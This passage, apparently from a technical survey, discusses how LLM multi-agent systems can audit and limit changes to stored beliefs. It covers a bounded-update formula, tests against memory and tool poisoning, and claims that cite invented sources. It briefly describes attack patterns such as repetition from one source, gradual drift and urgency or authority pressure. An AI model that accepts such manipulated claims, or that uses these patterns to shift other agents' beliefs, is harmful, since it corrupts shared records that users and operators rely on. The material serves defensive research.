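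When *MemTX* (2026) withdraws a belief, it also revokes the beliefs that depend on it and quarantines any summaries and shared copies. Actions need separate treatment because the system can't always undo them. It compensates for reversible actions and logs irreversible ones, which would include a notice already sent to customers. The system can't repair a conclusion if nobody recorded where that conclusion came from.

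Sometimes the orchestrator can avoid this bookkeeping by rechecking the evidence. *When Evidence Changes* (2026) found that, when records were short, re-reading the current ones used fewer resources than any memory system it tested.

### Auditing each change of belief

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed controlling how far each new message can change what a system accepts. By "belief" they mean a stored commitment that guides later actions. Each change has three stages:

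1. Propose: a language model extracts the claim, its evidence and the change that the message would make to the system's commitment.
2. Verify: software traces the evidence to its origin and treats reports with the same origin as dependent.
3. Commit: the system accepts the change, reduces it, holds it for checking or rejects it, and records the decision.

The largest change that one message can make is

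*B* = η*Q*(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*).

Here *Q* is the quality of the evidence, *u* is the uncertainty about the claim and *r* measures signs of pressure, such as urgency or appeals to authority. All three range from 0 to 1, and η sets the scale. With η at 1, *Q* at 0.5, *u* at 0.4 and *r* at 0, *B* is 0.3. A report that would otherwise raise the system's commitment to the retry diagnosis from 0.3 to 0.9 could then raise it only to 0.6. The system also compares the total commitment with all the evidence so far, so many small changes can't get around the limit.

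The formula allows smaller changes when uncertainty is high, but under Bayes' rule the same evidence changes a probability most when that probability is near one half. The limit could therefore delay a correct diagnosis early in an investigation, when good evidence should have the most influence.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on several kinds of attack. In a four-round test with GPT-4o mini, the unprotected agent accepted unsafe changes in 74 of 240 cases. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24, and the full system reduced it to zero without blocking any of the 219 legitimate changes that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed the checks for shared origins and accumulated commitment, the system let all 74 unsafe changes through.

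This result is promising, but the attacks used the same patterns that those checks look for, such as repetition from one source and gradual drift. In another test, the prototype stopped all 400 attacks involving tools and memory, but so did a simple list of trusted tools. Li and colleagues have not yet tested forged source records, corrupted registries or tasks where the available tools and evidence keep changing. They also plan to measure the overhead of the checks. The tests used deliberate attacks, so it is unclear how well the system would catch an honest mistake like the retry diagnosis.

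### When records protect a mistake

In Xie and colleagues' layer, confirming a false claim can be worse than leaving it unresolved. If a check wrongly confirms that retries caused all the double charges, the layer will pass any message that follows from this diagnosis. When the database subagent reports a double charge with no retry near it, the layer will mark the report as contradicted and send it back for a rewrite. The procedure has no step for reopening a confirmed claim, so it could suppress the evidence that would correct the mistake.

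A safer rule would have the system recheck both sides when strong evidence contradicts a confirmed claim. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* describes a method that goes partway, keeping both claims when it can't resolve a conflict.

Splitting a message into single claims can also change its meaning. "Retries charge customers twice if the processor replies after 30 seconds" might become "Retries charge customers twice" and "The processor sometimes replies after 30 seconds." The first claim is now too broad because it has lost its condition. Xie and colleagues did not test for this loss, but they found that only 40% of runs were free of the false claim when they removed the splitting step, so splitting is probably still worthwhile. The model that splits the message should keep conditions, dates and exceptions in the same claim as the statement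 they limit.

Finally, a cited source may be wrong, fail to support the claim, or be invented. In Kwon's tests, agents followed a false claim just as often when it cited an invented "system of record". The harness can prevent invented sources by filling in the source field itself, but it can't prevent a subagent from misreading a genuine one. For example, if the retry subagent compared two logs that use different time zones, its diagnosis may be false even though every entry it cites is real. The status field should therefore describe the check, such as "matched 40 double charges to retries by timestamp", instead of just "confirmed", so that a later reader has a reason to ask about the time zones.
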